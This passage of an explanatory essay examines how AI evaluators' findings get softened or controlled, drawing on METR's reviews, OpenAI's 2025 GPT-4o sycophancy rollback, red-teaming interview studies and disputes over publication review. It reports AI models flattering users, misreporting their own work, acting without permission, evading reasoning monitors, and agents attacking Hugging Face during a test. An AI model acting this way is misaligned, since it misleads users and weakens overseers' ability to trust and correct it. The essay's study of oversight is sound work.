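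The distinction matters because Anthropic can reuse a weak argument for a stronger model. When METR finished the May review, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be even more powerful and that it did not plan to release. Anthropic can't cite months of uneventful public use to defend an unreleased model. If it defended such a model with another survey like the one in February, the same flaws could be critical.

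METR could have told readers, in the same place as its agreement, how far that agreement extends. An invented version might run:

> We agree that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low, but mainly because of our own tests and months of public use. Anthropic's survey does not establish it. If Anthropic used the same argument for an unreleased model, we could not agree without further evidence.

This is no harsher than what METR wrote, and it still puts the favourable conclusion first. But an executive who forwarded only the opening sentence would also forward the reason not to rely on that conclusion next time.

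## GPT-4o in April 2025: testers' doubts beside good results

METR gave each of its criticisms of Anthropic a severity rating and a written explanation. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's own testers had much less specific concerns about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. They thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI's measurements generally looked good, so the company released the update, then withdrew it a few days later.

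OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is the fullest account. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The account is easier to believe because the company admits a mistake in it, but the testers have not published their own version.

### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had 500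 million weekly users.

OpenAI adjusts its models by scoring their responses with a set of reward signals, then training the models to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

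OpenAI had several ways of catching the problem. Automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users to compare it with the existing version, those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users trying to do direct harm. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

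OpenAI then considered whether to hold back the update because of these doubts alone. It decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it, but later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

### What the testers' concern lacked

The testers did not quantify their doubts or name the fault, and they apparently gave no severity rating. An executive who hears that a model feels off can't tell whether the problem is minor, such as too many exclamation marks, or dangerous, such as encouraging people to stop taking their medication.

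The testers could probably have found a number fairly quickly once they suspected flattery. An invented version of their finding might run:

> We described 50 bad plans to both versions, such as quitting a job to sell ice to penguins. The current version praised 9 and the update praised 37. We rate this significant because people ask ChatGPT for advice about their health and money.

A sycophancy score would have been much harder to set aside, but it might not have stopped the launch either. OpenAI did measure hallucination (a model's habit of stating false things as fact) and deception, but it says it had used those results more to track progress than to block a launch directly. It might have treated a sycophancy score the same way. The testers also lacked authority, because no rule required the company to wait when they were uneasy.

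It is unclear whether the testers softened their doubts. The mild phrase "slightly off" is OpenAI's paraphrase, and "felt" is the only word the company puts in quotation marks. The testers may have been blunter, or they may have been mild because they were unsure. The favourable results came from other tests, so OpenAI would have had them however the testers phrased their doubts. By OpenAI's account, its decision-makers noticed the concern, discussed it and gave it less weight than the results, which is an example of the deaf effect. The case can't show whether a positive summary written by the testers themselves would have helped or hurt.

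### When good results should outweigh a doubt

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, though he was judging with hindsight, after the doubters had turned out to be right. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic. It points out that odd models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to look at. It also says that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

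Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. They would feel uneasy about 4 faulty updates and 28.5 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have about a 12% chance of a serious fault. A company that blocked every such update would hold back about seven sound ones for each faulty one.

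How much good test results lower that 12% depends on whether the tests can catch the kind of fault that worries the testers. If they would catch nine in ten such faults, and sound updates always pass, then passing lowers the chance to about 1.4% and the company should usually go ahead. But if the tests don't cover that kind of fault, faulty updates pass as easily as sound ones, and the chance is still 12%.

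OpenAI was much closer to the second situation. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and some of its researchers' work on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of that process. The A/B test was even less reassuring than a missing test, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the update. Users tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so if the testers were right, OpenAI should have expected roughly the approval it saw.

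A 12% chance of a fault is more tolerable for a ChatGPT update, which OpenAI could undo in about a day, than for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which it could never recall. Undoing the update would still not help someone who had acted on the model's bad advice that weekend. OpenAI describes its choice as one between launching and withholding the update, but it had a third option. The testers' vague impressions were a poor reason to cancel the release but a decent reason to run another test, and the company could have waited a few days to find out what they had noticed.

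### Findings that arrive after the work is done

OpenAI's testers gave their opinion on a finished update. Most of the people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed also tested finished products.

The researchers found the 17 participants through social networks and then through referrals. The participants' average age was 26, more than half had done red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women. Five were university researchers, and most of the rest worked for technology companies or for firms that do red teaming for clients. Such a sample can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Junior testers may also not know the real reason a director rejected their finding.

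Ren and colleagues sort what they heard into three patterns. One is organisational resistance, where a company refuses to make the substantial change a finding calls for. For example, leaders furiously stopped the attacks on the weather-prediction system.

Organisational mediocrity means a company is willing to deal with harms but removes only the worst, often because that is all a regulator will punish. One expert, invited to test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. The test didn't cover harms that weren't on the list.

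With organisational inertia, testers find few problems because of how they work, and the company may conclude that the system is safe. One participant said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs where the training suggests they will be, which is where the developers have built defences. Another participant's manager told him to use his imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack described online.

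Kinder wording could plausibly reduce resistance, but it is hard to see how it could help with mediocrity or inertia. It won't add a harm to the regulator's list or reveal a fault that nobody looked for.

Even when developers resist a finding, whether they act on it depends on how much work the repair takes as well as how the report is worded. Suppose the engineers behind the invented email assistant could make its filter check attachments with two days' work at the design stage. Once the product is finished, the same change would take six weeks, because other teams have built on the filter and would have to repeat their tests. A manager who expects the fault to cause four weeks' worth of trouble would fix it at the design stage but not later. At the design stage, she would fix it even if a vague report halved her estimate. Once the product is finished, even a perfectly clear and courteous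 report wouldn't persuade her, and the testers would have to make the fault look more than 50% worse than it is.

Sunk costs make this harder. Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, but the people who approved the design may have to admit they chose badly. Ren and colleagues think this is partly why companies see red teams as disruptive, and they recommend involving red teams throughout development. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes starting before any design exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

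A drawback of involving testers earlier is that those who spend months beside the developers will learn how the developers think, which the interview participants blamed for unimaginative attacks. Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public for a fresh view, but these outsiders are likely to arrive late again.

GPT-4o fits these patterns only loosely. Nobody seems to have been furious with the testers, and holding back the update would have been much easier than rebuilding a product, since the previous version still worked. The closest match is inertia, because OpenAI had built its tests around harms it already knew how to measure.

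### Whether doubts have blocked a release since

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it committed to treating issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good.

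The best-known test of that promise came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, shortly before a planned October launch. So a finding did stop a release, even though it came late and was expensive to act on. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, describes these as results of two evaluations, so the researchers had more than an impression.

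This suggests that authority had shifted. In 2025 OpenAI mostly just tracked its measurements of deception, and in 2026 deception was one of two reasons for shelving a model. It is less clear whether the sycophancy episode caused the shift. The decision followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it could shelve the newer model and still offer customers a recent one.

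Good results can outweigh even a measured decline, much as they outweighed the testers' impression in 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI released the model anyway, and had arguments for doing so. The worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and the model did better on most other safety measures.

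Two other delays that year depended on rules or on outside authority. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because the model's cybersecurity skills required stronger safeguards under the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier postponed GPT-5.6 after the US government raised concerns.

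The closest example of OpenAI acting on a qualitative concern involved an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, so it paused access and wrote new tests. It could have done roughly the same with GPT-4o, although with the internal model it had seen specific behaviour and had no launch at stake.

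No public case appears to show OpenAI blocking a release because testers were uneasy while the measurements looked good. There may be private cases, since an update that never ships leaves little trace, but outsiders would have trouble judging them. After the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and that such choices shouldn't rest only on a company's voluntary process.

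OpenAI has also begun to address the timing of testers' doubts. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind the GPT-4o update. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the framework. If it follows through, testers could raise doubts during training, when the model is easier to change.

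## Who controls the wording: Google in 2020 and later disputes

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the GPT-4o testers how to phrase their doubts. But companies sometimes ask critics to sound more positive, and many reserve the right to approve what an outside evaluator publishes. In those cases the company is having the finding softened, usually before customers, regulators or the press see it, rather than the critic choosing to soften it so that a defensive company will accept it.

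### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) describes the best-documented request of this kind. Google already checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. In 2020 it added a second round of review, which employees said began in June. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The policy also covered China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

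The consultation came before the research, so it could affect which findings researchers produced as well as how they worded them. Reuters' evidence is mostly about wording, though. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, and it described how three papers changed.

| Subject of the paper | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
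| Systems that recommend content | Raised "concerns" about disinformation, unfair results, too little diversity of content and political polarisation | Says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content" |
| Understanding a foreign language | Referred more directly to mistakes by Google Translate | Says the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed "inaccurate translations" |
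| AI that repeats personal data and copyrighted text from its training | Explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Leaves out the legal risks |

Shortly before the first paper was published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". The authors later told reviewers that they had removed all references to Google products. The draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns.

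If the manager's caveat was sincere, it had little effect on the passage Reuters compared. The draft and the published sentence are both true, because a recommendation system can spread accurate information or disinformation. But the edit changed much more than the tone, because it replaced a warning with a benefit. A feedback sandwich would have kept the warning and surrounded it with praise.

Reuters' account doesn't establish that the manager's note caused this change, and it compares only a few passages, so the published paper may have been critical elsewhere. The published version didn't credit Google's researchers, and Reuters couldn't find out why. For each of the other two papers, Reuters relied on one unnamed person for what reviewers changed. Google declined to comment. The original headline, *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, makes one manager's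 remark about one paper sound like an order to the whole company.

The deleted references to legal risks may have been the most likely to prompt fixes. When Maass and colleagues wrote to German website owners, messages about the law led to more fixes than messages about privacy alone. Google's reviewers may have had a legitimate reason for the deletions, since computer scientists aren't lawyers and an opponent could quote their legal opinions in court.

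Four of Google's researchers, including the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Mitchell's colleague Timnit Gebru had left that month after questioning an order not to publish a paper on the risks of AI that mimics speech. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, objected that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing the work under way to address them. (Reuters couldn't determine whether the paper went through the "sensitive topics" review.)

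Dean's objection resembles the internal auditors' rule that a report should include what works. If the omitted work was real and relevant, it belonged in the paper. But auditors apply the rule to their own reports, and the managers whose projects they audit can't hold back a report until it includes enough positive findings.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), saying that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. His account is one former employee's impression, whereas Reuters had seen a draft and could compare it with the published paper.

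### What developers can change in an evaluator's text

Google was editing its own employees' writing. Outside evaluators have more freedom, but they often accept publication review, which gives the company a contractual right to see their text before publication and sometimes to change or block it.

METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss review, and OpenAI requested one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft when discussing its request for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions or takeaways.

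The request seemed reasonable, because a company won't show drafts to reviewers who then publish them. But it affected METR's discussion of the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully carried out. Reuters showed what had happened to Google's paper by comparing it with a draft. If evaluators can never mention drafts, readers will find it much harder to notice when a company has toned something down.

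Developers have more control over their own documents. The system card a developer publishes about a new model often summarises what outside testers found. In a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, OpenAI said it has the final say over the content of its system cards. Google DeepMind said the same about its model cards. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but they need its approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI also shows evaluators its summaries of their work so they can check the facts.

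One option in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey was a promise to publish an evaluator's full, unredacted report. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind chose it. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did, but it also chose the option for publishing reports after possible redactions, and it declined to name its evaluators.

A review can be openly critical even when the company under review has the right to block its publication. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in 2026, but the one METR published in May began by calling the company's argument inadequate. The veto may still have influenced the review in ways outsiders can't see, if METR chose which criticisms were worth a dispute while writing. Nothing public shows that METR did this in the May review, but it has described something similar in two other reports.

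One of them followed an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI could redact non-public information, except for the broad scope and terms of the work. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR then made corrections and edited the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

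Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its reviews left evaluators' judgements intact. As evidence, it quoted METR's statement that METR had made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone" in a previous report. METR could no longer say this about the tone of the newer report. METR doesn't list the edits, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI objected to a sarcastic aside or to a plain statement of something alarming.

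METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing. It still stands by its conclusions.

### A report that companies could not veto

Companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI starting to run without permission. The agreements gave none of the four companies a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

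The companies kept two other powers. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. This second power may have been more important, because a company that disliked METR's private report on it could have withdrawn without any public sign that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't know whether the companies in the report are the ones with less to hide.

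METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Cutting such claims is good practice in any report, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it didn't, the report would be somewhat more favorable than the evidence supports, even though every sentence in it was defensible.

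Still, the project weakens the usual argument for publication review, that companies won't give outsiders access unless they control the text. METR says it got both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. But the four developers may have agreed only because they could leave silently, and their willingness to participate doesn't show that others would accept the same terms.

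### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators learn much of what they know by questioning the developer's staff, as METR did at Anthropic, before the publication review at the end of an evaluation. In October 2026, a dispute began over how OpenAI's employees may talk to outsiders.

OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published a letter a week later.

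After what it called a thorough investigation, OpenAI said it had fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said in a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo from before the letter's publication, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with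 outside evaluators.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their firing. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Wang said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. All three also deny telling the news site The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

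Outsiders can't decide between these accounts because OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did, possibly for good reasons such as the former employees' privacy. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and "the way I communicated" could refer to the channel Korbak used or to the amount of detail he shared. Nobody involved has claimed that OpenAI objected to a critical tone, so the case isn't evidence that the company punishes people for wording a finding too bluntly.

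It could still affect how OpenAI's employees word things. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that if conduct that was normal a month earlier now leads to dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. An employee who has to guess will probably tell an evaluator less and choose vaguer words. People already dislike passing on bad news even when the worst likely result is an awkward meeting. However, the claim that colleagues have become afraid comes from three people with a reason to make it, and any company has to enforce its confidentiality rules against all staff, including safety staff.

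The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, and in November it included METR in its new programme of on-site assessments. That doesn't settle why it dismissed the researchers. In late October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported the same two incompatible explanations.

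### Why required praise tells readers less

Readers can learn something from a tester's praise when the tester is free to leave it out. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 models are sound, and testers who write freely praise 90% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones. They praise 54 sound models and 8 faulty ones, so a praised model has an 87% chance of being sound.

If developers insisted on praise in half of the reports that would otherwise have had none, testers would praise 57 sound models and 24 faulty ones, and the chance that a praised model is sound would fall to 70%. If every report had to contain praise, that chance would fall to 60%, the same as readers would have estimated without reading the report.

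The requirement misleads readers most before they learn of it, because they would go on believing the 87% figure. Once they know, they have to discount all praise, including testers' sincere praise. A developer with a sound model then loses too, because it can't benefit from honest praise.

In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR thanks OpenAI's staff, calls the company "very forthcoming", and describes the exercise as an excellent precedent for independent investigations. METR probably believes all of this, but it also says that it edited the tone after OpenAI's comments, so readers can't take the praise entirely at face value. They can put more weight on the supporting facts, such as that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice, because a company can get an honest evaluator to change its tone more easily than to invent facts.

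Voluntary and required praise are harder to separate in practice than in this example. No clause required METR to write favorably about the companies in its industry report, but it wanted to keep working with them and says that this influenced its decisions. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access may write what the developer wants without the two ever discussing it.

Controlling the published wording affects fixes differently from softening the original finding. OpenAI's researchers had METR's 17 recommendations long before METR wrote its public post. After the Hugging Face attack, METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The engineers who could fix the faults therefore saw the fuller account. Outsiders got less detail, which left them less able to press the company to act. That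 pressure probably matters, because developers care a lot about whether a reporter will go public, and a developer that can approve the public text has less reason to worry about publication.

### Correcting errors without softening findings

Some kinds of review are justified. Publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the fault would help attackers. Evaluators also make mistakes that only the developer can spot, and Anthropic answered several of METR's objections with information METR didn't have. And a developer would share fewer secrets with the evaluator if it couldn't keep any of them out of the report.

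Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes letting managers correct factual errors in a red team's report but not delete, soften or rewrite its findings. A committee of the board would commission the red team and hear its findings directly, and managers would respond in a separate document. If managers denied the red team access to something, it could report the refusal as a finding.

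Janssen works for a consultancy and says that nobody has yet tested the design. It is also meant for boards that are deciding whether to approve a company's AI strategy, not for tests of a model. Applied to the invented email assistant, it might work like this:

| The company asks the testers to | The testers' answer |
|---|---|
| Correct the count to 30 of 48, because two trials used an old version | Yes, after checking the records |
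| Say that the assistant refused all 50 times when they typed the instructions into the chat window | Yes, because it is true and helps to locate the fault |
| Leave out the exact text of the attack until there is a fix | Yes in the public version, with a note that something is missing |
| Change "critical" to "significant" | No, unless they misapplied the published criteria |
| Begin with a paragraph about the team's commitment to safety | No, but the company can write this in its own response |

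The third request falls outside Janssen's rule, because a board can read the whole report in private and the public can't. A public version of the rule would therefore need a security exception, which companies would be tempted to apply too broadly. For instance, OpenAI objected to METR's comparison with a draft on grounds of confidentiality, but no attacker would have learned much from the criteria for a High rating.

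Evaluators could limit this by disclosing what they changed and why. METR already states at the top of its reports whether a company redacted anything important. These statements cover missing information but not changes in emphasis, so METR was able to edit the tone of the Hugging Face report without telling readers which passages it had changed. Its footnote on the gpt-oss post is a better example to follow, because it describes the one material edit and gives OpenAI's reason for it.

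Janssen would bar red teams from having a financial stake in the strategy they examine. Neither that rule nor disclosure would catch an evaluator who softens a finding before the company reads it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it still worried about whether developers would invite outsiders in again. Having the board commission the work might help more, provided that the managers whose project the red team criticises have no say in whether the team is invited back.
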